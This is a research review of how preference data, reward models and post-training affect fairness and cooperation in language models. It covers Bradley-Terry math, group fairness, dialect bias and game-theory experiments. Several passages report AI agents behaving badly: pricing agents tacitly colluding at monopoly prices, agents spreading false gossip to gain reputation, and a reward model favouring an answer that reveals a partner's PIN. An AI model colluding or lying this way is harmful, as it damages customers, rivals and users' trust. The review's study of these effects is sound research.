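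*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) criticizes earlier tests of reputation among language models. One study included altruistic agents from the start, which makes it hard to tell how much the reputation system contributed. Another used games with a fixed end, where self-interested players have no reason to cooperate in the last round and therefore none in any earlier round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* instead uses a repeated donation game between models instructed to be self-interested. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that gossip can sustain cooperation when each model reads the others' messages before it acts.

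*The Reciprocity Gradient* studies whether agents can discover cooperation through reputation from training gradients alone. It distinguishes this question from whether pretrained language models can cooperate using reputation. Those models were trained on a lot of text about gossip, trust and retaliation, so their success shows that they can use a reputation system when they have one, but not whether rewards would have taught them to build it.

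Gossip can also mislead raters. The same paper cites a 2007 experiment in which people acted on third-party reports even when the reports were unreliable. An agent might improve its standing by spreading false reports that damage a rival's, and a reward that depends on reputation would reinforce the lying along with any honest help the agent gave.

### Comparing material and social rewards directly

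None of this work shows whether social reinforcement produces a different disposition from material reinforcement, because the experiments also changed the task, the behaviour rewarded or the information available. A limited literature search found no experiment that trained the same system on both kinds of reward for the same behaviour.

*Value Internalization* (2024) comes closest to showing an effect specific to social rewards. A simulated agent learned to walk to a green square while a caregiver rewarded it for doing so, and an ordinary learner lost the behaviour after the caregiver left. But points might well have had the same effect. When rewards stop, whether they came from a caregiver or a game program, everything the agent does scores below its recent average for a while, so REINFORCE makes those actions less likely.

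Yu, Qi and colleagues found that, in the simulated Sotopia conversations described earlier, a model trained on rewards for its goal, its relationships and the knowledge it gained did better than one trained on a single kind of reward. The comparison is limited, however, because the same AI grader supplied all the scores and each kind of reward encouraged different behaviour.

A direct test would start with copies of one language model and have each divide 10 coins with a partner. Every copy would need the same prompts, training algorithm, number of updates and penalty for diverging from the starting model. The rewards would also need the same average size and spread, since a noisier reward can slow learning whether it comes from a person or a program.

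If the experimenters held everything fixed, including the reward for each action, the copies would receive the same updates and could differ only by chance. The experimenters would therefore have to change one feature of the reward at a time, as in the following examples.

| Version | Who sets the reward | What the reward depends on | Can the agent sway it with words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | A program | The actual split | No |
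| Informed approval | A rater | The actual split | No |
| Replayed approval | A program that copies the rater's recorded scores | The actual split | No |
| Persuadable approval | A rater | The agent's account of the split | Yes |

A difference between points and informed approval would reflect the rater's standards, such as a preference for 6-4 over 5-5 when the agent did more of the work. In replayed approval, a program gives the same scores for the same splits, which tests whether the rater's presence matters. The result should match informed approval, and a mismatch would point to a flaw in the experiment. The first calculation in this section predicts the largest change in the last version, where an agent can keep more coins and describe the split as even.

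For language models, the experimenters would also have to control what the model reads. A message such as "thank you, that was generous" can change the model's next choice without updating its parameters, just as payoffs in a prompt can. Each version of the experiment would need two groups of model copies, one that sees the points or praise as text and one that sees neutral text of the same length. The training algorithm would receive the same rewards in both groups.

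After training, all the copies would divide coins with unfamiliar partners, without reward or feedback. Only some of these partners would be able to verify the split. The experimenters would record how much each copy gave away, whether it described the split truthfully, and how much a greedy partner could take from it. They would also have to repeat the training with several random seeds, since in Piche and colleagues' work the seed alone determined whether some agents learned to cooperate.

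## How preference data and reward models encode fairness

During training, the model writes several answers to each of thousands of prompts, faster than a person could rate them. So developers collect a limited set of comparisons between answers, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores from then on. The reward therefore depends on who compared the answers, how the fitting procedure combined their choices, and which language model the developers built the reward model from.

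### From comparisons to a reward

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, set out the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune a language model on demonstrations. The model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a reward model, usually another language model that outputs a single number, $r$, for a prompt and an answer. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to the raters' choices:

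$$P(X \succ Y)=\frac{e^{r(X)}}{e^{r(X)}+e^{r(Y)}}=\sigma\big(r(X)-r(Y)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer X to answer Y, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This probability is 50 per cent when the two scores are equal, 73 per cent when X scores 1 point higher and 88 per cent when X scores 2 points higher.

Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over all the comparisons:

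$$-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Each comparison trains the reward model to widen the gap between the two answers' scores, measured as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The size of the gradient on the gap is $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$. If the model gave an answer an 88 per cent probability of being chosen, the gradient is 0.12 when that answer is chosen and 0.88, in the opposite direction, when the other one is. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it.

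Reinforcement learning then raises the language model's average score, usually with a KL penalty of strength $b$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability under $\pi_0$ by $e^{r/b}$ and rescales, which is the exponential formula from the section on reward size.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the algebra behind it. Solving the exponential formula for the reward gives

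$$r(x,y)=b\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. Any language model $\pi$ therefore has an implicit reward, which is high for answers that became more likely during training. The unknown term $c(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(X\succ Y)=\sigma\!\left(b\log\frac{\pi(X\mid x)}{\pi_0(X\mid x)}-b\log\frac{\pi(Y\mid x)}{\pi_0(Y\mid x)}\right)$$

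DPO adjusts the language model directly, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

### One score for raters who disagree

Suppose response X recommends dividing an inheritance equally, and response Y recommends a larger share for the child who nursed the parents. Seventy per cent of raters prefer X with probability 0.9, and the other 30 per cent prefer it with probability 0.2. If the data don't record which group a rater belongs to, the reward model can only fit the pooled rate, 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The loss is smallest when $\sigma(\text{gap})$ equals that rate, so the reward gap between X and Y is $\ln(0.69/0.31)$, or about 0.80.

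| Raters | Probability of preferring X | Reward gap in favour of X |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (70%) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Minority (30%) | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Everyone pooled | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The fitted gap accurately predicts what a randomly chosen rater would pick, but training to maximise the reward can turn a 69-31 split in opinion into one answer for every user, including those who usually prefer Y. If the language model is equally likely to give either answer before training, the exponential formula implies that it will recommend X 69 per cent of the time with $b=1$, 96 per cent with $b=0.25$ and over 99.9 per cent with $b=0.1$. When X and Y are the only answers in a group, the size of the gap has no effect in GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

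DPO has the same problem because it fits the same pooled rate. With $b=0.1$, the odds of X over Y must grow about 3,000-fold before DPO matches a rate of 69 per cent.

Pooling also limits how much a strong preference can count. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer X with probability 0.9, a reward gap of 2.20, and 40 per cent prefer Y with probability 0.999, a reward gap of 6.91 the other way. The pooled rate is 54 per cent for X, so training favours X. A size-weighted average of the two groups' rewards would favour Y by 1.44 points. This assumes that a more consistent choice reflects a stronger preference, which may be wrong, since people can choose consistently even when they care little about the difference.

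### A reward model for each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that no single reward can align a model with diverse preferences. Its remedy is to fit a reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$ and then train the language model for whichever group does worst:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,[r_u]\;-\;b\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

This is the worst-off criterion from the discussion of welfare functions, applied to groups of raters. Applying it requires knowing how well off each group is, but comparisons show only differences in reward between responses. Someone therefore has to choose a zero point for each group's reward, and the outcome in the inheritance example depends on that choice. The table leaves out the KL penalty and shows gains and losses relative to a model that always recommends X.

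| Where each group's reward is zero | How often the model recommends X | Majority's average loss | Minority's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At answer X | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| At the group's preferred answer | 61% | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Halfway between the two answers | 50% | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| At the group's less preferred answer | 39% | 1.35 | 0.85 |
| At answer Y | 0% | 2.20 | 1.39 |

Whatever the zero point, each switch from X to Y makes a member of the majority lose about 1.6 times what a member of the minority gains. Because the majority has more members, its total loss is 3.7 times the minority's total gain. An egalitarian might accept that loss, but a developer who adopts the method without examining the zero point could get any of the results in the table.

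*MPO* (2025) objects that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and that fitting several reward models and then running reinforcement learning on them takes a lot of compute. It instead mixes preferences in a post-processing step. The exponential formula shows why this can work. If a developer has already trained one model per group, raising each model's probabilities to a power equal to its weight and multiplying the results gives the same policy as training on the weighted average of the groups' rewards. In the example, with $b=1$, the mixed model would recommend X 75 per cent of the time with weights of 70 and 30 per cent, and 60 per cent of the time with equal weights. The developer can therefore change the majority's loss by adjusting the weights, without another training run.

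Preference matching, which Song, Yao and colleagues mention, aims instead for the model's answers to vary as people's preferences do. In the example, the model would recommend X 69 per cent of the time. The majority would get the answer it usually dislikes in 31 per cent of cases and the minority in 69 per cent, so neither group could rely on the advice. Song, Yao and colleagues object more broadly that methods of this kind assume all groups ask the same questions.

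Both groups could get the answer they prefer if the prompt revealed who was asking and the reward model took that into account. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested this on open reward models by adding a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or a survey question with its answer. The effects were small (0.06 to 0.15 on a standardised scale), and in most cases the scores matched the group's real opinions better without the addition. Most of those reward models date from 2023, so newer ones may respond more.

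### Whose opinions match the scores

Elle's main experiment used 493 questions from American opinion surveys, with answers broken down by 60 demographic groups. Seven reward models scored every answer option, and Elle used the exponentials from the Bradley-Terry model to convert each reward model's scores into percentages, as if it were a population of respondents. A group's alignment with a reward model is 1 if their percentages are identical and 0 if they are as far apart as possible.

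The ranking of the groups was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The scores best matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education, which is surprising because the models learned from paid raters' judgements of chatbot answers. One possible explanation is that some reward models give all the options similar scores. Their percentages would then be nearly flat and would best match the groups whose own opinions are most evenly spread, so the models could agree on the ranking without favouring any group's views. Including an artificial model that gives every option the same score would show how much of the pattern comes from this effect.

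Elle also tested the models for stereotypes and found no common direction of bias. UltraRM consistently scored stereotyped sentences above their opposites, while several other models scored the two about equally.

### Dialect

The most detailed measurements concern African American Language (AAL). *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, some of them trained with DPO, on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models that gives each prompt a better and a worse answer. A rule-based program translated the prompts and answers into AAL to test whether the models still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell for all 17, by 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12. One model scored a refusal higher when a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but in the AAL version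 it gave the higher score to the answer that supplied a PIN.

The models also scored the translated answers lower than the originals, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, nine models scored the AAL version higher, six scored the mainstream version higher and two showed no significant difference. In the translated answers, the models may have been penalising stilted text as well as dialect, since AAL-speaking linguistics students had rated the naturalness of one of the program's components at about 3 out of 5. The human-written texts are limited too, because most were tweets and none came with a prompt.

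When the prompt was in AAL, all 17 reward models scored a reply in mainstream English higher than one in AAL, so training on their scores would steer conversations away from the user's dialect. It is less clear whether users would mind. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

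A newer test found smaller differences. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) had ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters score the same correct answer to a reasoning problem written once in standard English and once in AAL. Eight models had a significant gap between the two scores, but it was at most 0.25 standard deviations, and its direction depended on the task. On average, standard English scored higher for algorithm problems and AAL scored higher for logic and planning, with no reliable difference in mathematics.

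Even a large gap of this kind would often do no harm in training, because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt and DPO compares pairs of them. If every answer to an AAL prompt scores 2 points lower, the 2 points cancel, just as $c(x)$ did. The gap would matter if a developer used the scores to choose which conversations to keep as training data. The drops in accuracy in Mire and colleagues' study are more worrying, because they mean the worse answer to an AAL prompt more often scores higher than the better one.

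The same reasoning weakens Song, Yao and colleagues' finding that all eight reward models they tested were unfair to groups. They had the models score real scientific abstracts, 2,000 from each of eight disciplines, and found that average scores differed significantly between disciplines. But these differences are between prompts, and academic disciplines are a poor substitute for demographic groups.

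They also report that the two models ranked highest on RewardBench were the fairest. Their measure was the largest difference between disciplines' average scores, divided by the overall average. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores changes this measure but not how the model would train a language model. For example, averages of 1 and 2 differ by 67 per cent of their mean, but adding 10 to each reduces this to 9 per cent. On a test statistic that adding a constant does not affect, the top-ranked model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, had the second-largest differences of the eight models.

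### Values that come from the base model

A reward model's preferences can come from the language model it is built on as well as from raters. Christian and colleagues had ten leading open reward models score every word in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to "the greatest thing ever". They repeated this with 53 variations of the prompt, including the worst thing. Models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement and freedom, while models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

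Llama-based models ranked words about fairness and authority higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care and loyalty higher. On the prompts about the worst thing, the two groups did not reliably differ in how they ranked fairness words. Ranking the word "fairness" highly also does not show that a model would rank an even split highly.

To find the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical comparisons, starting from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model. The gap between achievement words and relationship words was widest early in training and then narrowed, but with 77,000 comparisons it levelled off without closing. Roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma but did not bring models built on Alibaba's Qwen into line with the other two. A developer who pays for carefully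 balanced ratings may therefore still get a reward model whose values come partly from another company's pretraining data.

### Scoring a fair division

All these measurements concern the treatment of groups or the appeal of words. A limited literature search found no study that tested how reward models score fair and unfair divisions, or cooperative and selfish moves in a game.

*Fair Like Us?* (2026) provides indirect evidence by testing whether several ordinary language models judged particular allocations to be fair. Some allocations were proportional, a standard notion of fairness under which each of $n$ people receives at least $1/n$ of the total by their own valuation. Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all of these fair, while Gemma 3 27B judged only 35 per cent fair. When the prompt described a selfish persona, Phi-4's figure fell from 100 to 3 per cent, while Gemini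 2.5 Pro's did not change.

Testing reward models for fairness would take little compute because it requires no training. The prompt could ask for a division of 10 coins between two people who did equal work, and the answers could propose 5-5, 6-4 and 8-2 in otherwise identical wording. The Bradley-Terry formula would convert the difference between two answers' scores into a predicted preference. If the even split scored 0.8 higher than another answer, the prediction would be that 69 per cent of raters would choose the even split. Swapping the two people's names would test for equal treatment, and changing who did the work would show whether the model distinguishes a fair division from an equal one.

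### Written principles and AI judges

The comparisons can also come from a language model. Yu and colleagues list several methods in which one supplies the feedback or even designs the reward function. In one common version, developers write principles, show an AI judge two answers and ask which one follows the principles better. They then fit the same Bradley-Terry model to the judge's choices. Anthropic's Constitutional AI of 2022 is the best-known example, and the written criteria in OpenAI's training on beneficial traits serve a similar purpose.

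Replacing many raters with one judge hides their disagreement but doesn't resolve it. A principle such as "prefer the fairer answer" doesn't specify whether the child who nursed the parents should inherit more. If the judge picks the equal division 99 times out of 100, the fitted gap is 4.6, compared with 0.80 for the divided raters. The reward would then favor equal division far more strongly than the public does, and the studies of base models and of allocations both suggest that a different judge could prefer the unequal division.

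Developers can also train a reward model specifically for fairness. Hall and collaborators (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, built one that scores the reasoning a language model writes before a decision. They trained it on labels from either a hand-built test of social bias or another language model. They judged it by whether decisions had similar error rates for different groups, so "fairness" here again means equal treatment. The reward model's documentation says it is not intended for high-stakes decisions, where such a score would be most useful.

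### Grading what many agents do together

Suppose two rival shops each ask a chatbot how to set a price, and it advises both to match the competitor and avoid a price war. A rater who reads either conversation would probably find the advice sensible. Prices stay high only when both shops get this advice, and no rater compares the two answers. Chen, Hansen and Lu make this argument in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* and warn that a model that is harmless in conversation could still do damage when it sets prices repeatedly. More or better raters would not help, because the conversations they read don't contain the information they need.

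The economists evaluate models by putting them into games and simulated markets and grading the outcomes. They tested GPT-4o and two versions they had fine-tuned to imitate a self-interested agent and *homo moralis*, an agent that considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Two copies of a model, prompted not to undermine profits, repeatedly posted prices. The original GPT-4o drifted to the monopoly price and sometimes above it, without the sellers communicating, and the self-interested version settled at the monopoly price. The *homo moralis* version resisted stable collusion and moved towards competitive prices when the prompt encouraged it to explore.

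The simulation shows that joint behaviour can be measured, but the last result is odd. If payoffs are the sellers' profits, a seller who asks what would happen if both charged the same price should choose the monopoly price, which maximises their profits. The fine-tuned model may have learned a looser idea of moral conduct that also considers the customers' interests. The same fine-tuning raised its accuracy on part of a social-bias test from 0.72 to 0.97, which also suggests that it learned something broader than the formula.

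Chen and colleagues trained the models by imitation on other games and used the market only as a test. But X and Y in the Bradley-Terry formula don't have to be single answers. Yu and colleagues describe learning from comparisons between whole stretches of behaviour, and raters could likewise compare records of two simulated markets. The resulting score would reward all the agents for a joint outcome, so it would have the free-riding and noise problems of shared rewards. The choice of raters would matter even more than it does for single answers, because shop owners and their customers would probably disagree about which market went better.

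## Cooperation before and after post-training in released models

Companies train chatbots to imitate demonstrations, write answers that raters prefer and solve problems correctly. They rarely train them on the payoffs of economic games, so any change in how readily the models cooperate is a side effect. Measuring it requires comparing the same model at several stages of training, which outsiders can do only when a developer releases the intermediate versions.

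Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *COOPSHIFT*, tested seven small open models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) at three stages of training. The base version has only learned to predict text. The SFT version has also had supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. The version they call Aligned then had preference or reward training: DPO for four of the models, reinforcement learning from human feedback for two, and GRPO for one (DeepSeekMath).

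### Seven games over 200 rounds

Each version played copies of itself for 200 rounds. The prompt gave the payoffs, set the goal of earning as many points as possible in the long run, and put the chance of another round at 99 per cent. The model wrote a rationale before each move. It could see the last 2 rounds in one condition and up to 40 in the other. Liu and colleagues also varied the payoffs, for a total of 84 configurations across seven games.

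The table shows how often each version cooperated with 40 rounds visible, averaged over the seven models and the payoffs. For the traveller's dilemma, it instead shows the average size of the claim, scaled from 0 (the lowest allowed) to 100 (the highest).

| Game | Cooperative choice | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute to the pot | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Shared resource | Harvest less | 65% | 31% | 23% |
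| Donation | Pay to help the other two players | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Pay for something everyone gets if anyone pays | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | Join a project that pays only if enough players join | 87% | 76% | 78% |
| Traveller's dilemma | Claim a high amount | 40 | 67 | 62 |

In the seventh game, an investor decides whether to trust two other players with money. Both post-trained versions again cooperated less than the base version.

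The traveller's dilemma is the exception to the drop in cooperation after post-training. In this game, two players each claim an amount, and both receive the lower of the two claims. If the claims differ, the lower claimant also gets a bonus and the higher claimant pays a penalty. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, but both do better if both claim a lot. Post-training raised the models' claims.

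Post-training also made the models' cooperation depend more on the return from contributing. In the public goods game, each point contributed returned between 0.4 and 0.8 points to every player, including the contributor. As the return fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the contribution rate of the SFT versions fell from 43.2 to 33.7 per cent and that of the Aligned versions from 42.2 to 31.4 per cent. The rate of the base versions fell only from 59.8 to 57.2 per cent.

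The post-trained versions' lower cooperation rates did not serve their self-interest. The models were prompted to seek long-run points, and in a group of copies with a 99 per cent chance of another round, steady cooperation earns each player more than steady defection. In the public goods and donation games, both post-trained versions earned fewer points on average than the base versions.

### The effect of a longer history

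*The Memory Curse*, an earlier 2026 paper by many of the same researchers, found that language-model agents can cooperate less when their prompts contain more past rounds. Liu and colleagues asked whether post-training makes this worse. Using the six games in which players choose whether to cooperate, they subtracted each version's cooperation rate with 2 visible rounds from its rate with 40. The table gives the change in percentage points.

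| Model | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu 3 | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Zephyr | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| **Average** | **−1.2** | **−8.1** | **−10.9** |

About 70 per cent of the added decline appeared during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations. The SFT versions lost 6.9 points more than the base versions, with a 95 per cent interval, implied by the published average and spread, of about 0.2 to 13.7 points, barely excluding zero. Preference or reward training added another 2.8 points to the decline, with an interval from −1.2 to 6.9 that includes zero. In OLMo-3, preference training reversed part of the decline.

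Training on demonstrations involves no reward, so if post-training does weaken cooperation over long games, most of the effect in these models appears before they receive any reward. The study can't identify what in the demonstrations is responsible, because each developer used a different set and none varied its set for the experiment.

A small change in a model's habits could also produce a large change in these games, because every player is a copy. Suppose each copy cooperates with probability $a + bx$, where $x$ is how often its partners have cooperated recently. The group settles where $x = a + bx$, which gives

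$$x = \frac{a}{1-b}.$$

With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.6$, the copies eventually cooperate half the time. If training lowers $a$ by 5 percentage points, to 0.15, cooperation falls by 12.5 points, to 37.5 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar feedback process, in which a model withdraws after a defection, its partners see this, and none of them readily resumes cooperating. They note that contributions to public goods similarly decline in groups of people, partly because many people give a little less than others do.

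### Did the base models understand the games?

Several of the base models apparently did not respond to the history at all, so a longer history could not have worsened their behaviour. SmolLM2's base version contributed in 99.8 to 100 per cent of public goods decisions whatever the payoffs, and its average change with a longer history was zero. OLMo-3's base version contributed between 3 and 20 per cent of the time. The base average of 58 per cent combines models that behaved very differently, and some of them may have been repeating one answer regardless of the game.

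The payoff results suggest the same thing. In the donation game, as the total benefit to the other players fell from 2.4 to 1.1 times the donor's cost, the base versions' average cooperation stayed between 52.9 and 54.3 per cent. Part of the apparent decline in cooperation may therefore come from models learning to use the information in the prompt. A model that starts to respond to costs and past defections will cooperate less in most of these games, even if it had no cooperative disposition to begin with.

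Liu and colleagues reply that some base models do respond to history, and they name InternLM2 and the Qwen3 base model behind Nemotron-Cascade. These two are therefore the most informative cases. After post-training, the effect of a long history became smaller in InternLM2 but larger in Nemotron-Cascade. The evidence that post-training amplifies the memory curse comes mainly from the five other models, whose base versions changed by 0 to 1.7 points with a long history.

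A better baseline would be a base model that has been shown to understand the rules. Experimenters could ask each version which move has the higher payoff in a given round, and compare cooperation only where the answers are right.

### When later training raised one-shot cooperation

Preference and reward training looked better when Liu and colleagues asked the models for a single decision with no history. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more the Aligned versions cooperated than the SFT versions.

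| Game | One decision | 200 rounds, 40 visible |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | +8.6 | −0.8 |
| Shared resource | +3.5 | −7.1 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | +2.7 | −7.3 |
| Assurance | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| Donation | −1.7 | −4.2 |
| Trust | −3.9 | +0.2 |

Most of the one-shot differences are small compared with the variation between models, and only the gain in public goods has a 95 per cent interval that excludes zero. The clearest sign that repeated play matters comes from the volunteer's dilemma, where the comparison shifted against the Aligned version in all seven models when play was repeated.

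An evaluation based on single decisions would have suggested that the last stage of training made models more willing to contribute to public goods, but this advantage disappeared over 200 rounds.

Part of the explanation could be that each version plays against its own copies, so the versions face different histories. Liu and colleagues removed this difference by giving the SFT and Aligned versions the same saved records from earlier public goods games, and compared their choices with the records shown and hidden. When the prompt described a 99 per cent chance of another round, cooperation rates with the records hidden work out at about 58 per cent for the SFT versions and 63 per cent for the Aligned ones. Both fell to about 42 per cent when the records were shown. Showing the records also lengthened the prompt, which may explain some of the drop.

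Showing the records lowered contributions even when the prompt said that the current round was the last, by 16 points in the SFT versions and 12 in the Aligned ones, although the results varied a lot between models. A purely strategic player would ignore the records in a final round, because withholding earns more whatever happened before. The drop therefore looks more like a reaction to how others behaved than a calculation about the future.

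Later training can also restore cooperation. Liu and colleagues followed Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade through seven released stages. After the training on human feedback, a round of reinforcement learning on following instructions raised cooperation in single decisions and in repeated games with either a shorter or longer history. However, lengthening the history still reduced cooperation more in every later version than in the base model.

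### Less cooperative or less human?

Two other papers from 2026 examine how well base and post-trained models predict choices that people actually made, which is a different question from how much the models cooperate. They are *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* by Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, and *Post-training Makes Large Language Models Less Human-like* by Binz, Akata and colleagues.

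A model can become less cooperative than its base version and still move closer to human behaviour. For example, people contributed an average of 37.7 per cent in the earlier public goods experiments that Affonso collected. In Liu and colleagues' study, the base versions average 58.2 per cent and the SFT versions average 37.7 per cent. The match with the human figure is a coincidence, because the human experiments used different payoffs and far fewer than 200 rounds.

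A model can also match people's average contribution rate without matching their individual choices. Suppose people contribute 60 per cent of the time after a cooperative round and 15 per cent after an uncooperative one, and both kinds of round are equally common. A model that contributes 37.5 per cent of the time after either kind of round would have the same average, but it would not share people's tendency to contribute more after cooperative rounds.

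Liu and colleagues note that in research on predicting human choices, aligned models do better in some one-shot games and first rounds, before any history of play has built up. This fits their own finding that the advantage of post-training appears in single decisions.

### Models rewarded for correct answers

Since 2024, companies have trained many models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. These reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. The reward has nothing to do with sharing, but a habit of searching for the best answer might carry over to games in which a player does best by free-riding.

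*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a public goods game based on a human experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. Each received 20 tokens a round and chose between two groups, only one of which let members reward or punish one another. The experimenters multiplied the tokens contributed to each group by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. With all seven players in one group, a contributed token returned only 0.23 tokens to the contributor.

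In the group with sanctions, a member could spend 1 token to give another member 1 token or to take away 3. Each member would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperated fully and nobody punished anyone, and 40 if everyone free-rode. The prompt included the rules and the history but no suggested goal.

| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Average earnings per round | Share contributing 5 or less |
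|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 69% |

People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama. The reasoning models, whose names begin with "o", all contributed less than the ordinary models. The models' written justifications tended to be about self-interest when cooperation failed and about the group when it succeeded.

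Models that contributed more did not always earn more. At high effort, o3-mini contributed more than twice as much as o1-mini but earned 37.0 tokens a round, less than a group of pure free-riders would. This is probably because its agents punished almost as much as they rewarded, and each punishment takes a total of 4 tokens from the two players involved. GPT-4o never punished anyone and earned the most, despite contributing less than Llama.

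Tewolde and colleagues cite Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), together with *Corrupted by Reasoning*, for the finding that training models to reason leads to more free-riding and less cooperation.

Their own experiments with newer models complicate that account. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a small Qwen model in one-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and a trust game. All of them defected, usually 100 per cent of the time. This included the Qwen model, which is not a reasoning model, and Gemini with its reasoning switched off. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, still cooperated about half the time, though it free-rode in about 80 per cent of public goods games.

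These models cooperated more when the rules made cooperation worthwhile. Tewolde and colleagues scaled average payoffs so that 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from universal cooperation.

| Rules | Average payoff | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no aids | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with one partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, with a record of each partner's past moves | 0.32 | not tested |
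| The same, with the records of the partner's partners as well | 0.23 | not tested |
| A mediator that moves for players who delegate | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The two reputation systems worked worst, and giving models more information about their partners lowered the payoff. This resembles the memory curse, although the extra information here was about other players' games. In repeated play, showing 2, 3 or 4 past rounds made no difference. This does not contradict Liu and colleagues, whose longer history was ten times as long.

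### Separating reward training from its companions

o1-mini and Llama come from different companies, learned from different text and demonstrations, and write different amounts of reasoning before they choose. Reward training is therefore one of several possible explanations for any difference in how much they cooperate. Some narrower comparisons help to separate these explanations.

| Comparison | What differs | Result |
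|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1-mini | Reward training, length of reasoning, probably other training | Contributions of 13.7 and 5.4 tokens |
| o3-mini at low and high effort | Length of reasoning | Contributions of 9.3 and 12.6 tokens |
| Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning | Written reasoning before the choice | Both defect |
| DeepSeekMath before and after GRPO | Reward training on mathematics | Loss from a longer history grows from 5.6 to 9.7 points |

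Longer reasoning at the moment of choice does not appear to be the cause of the lower cooperation. o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, though its behaviour also became more extreme. At high effort, it contributed 15 tokens or more in 66 per cent of its decisions, compared with none at low effort, while the share of decisions in which it contributed almost nothing rose from 7 to 30 per cent. Gemini behaved much the same in one-round games with and without reasoning. These results don't rule out the training as a cause, because the models had already gone through it in both settings. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train even ordinary models on text that reasoning models produced, which would explain why the two kinds behave alike.

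DeepSeekMath gives the clearest evidence about reward training, because its developers trained the SFT version with GRPO on mathematics problems. The effect of a long history grew by 4.1 points after this training. But this is one small model, and preference training in Tülu 3, which had no reward for solving problems, produced a larger increase of 6.9 points.

The wording of the prompt differs between the studies and may matter as much as the training. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a model that follows this instruction has to defect, so its choice is little evidence of what it would do unprompted. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not specify a goal. GPT-4o contributed 69 per cent of its tokens in their game, whereas it contributed about 20 per cent of the time in Tewolde and colleagues' public goods game. The instruction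 can't explain the whole gap, because the games also differ in length and in whether they allow punishment, but the gap is larger than most differences between training stages.

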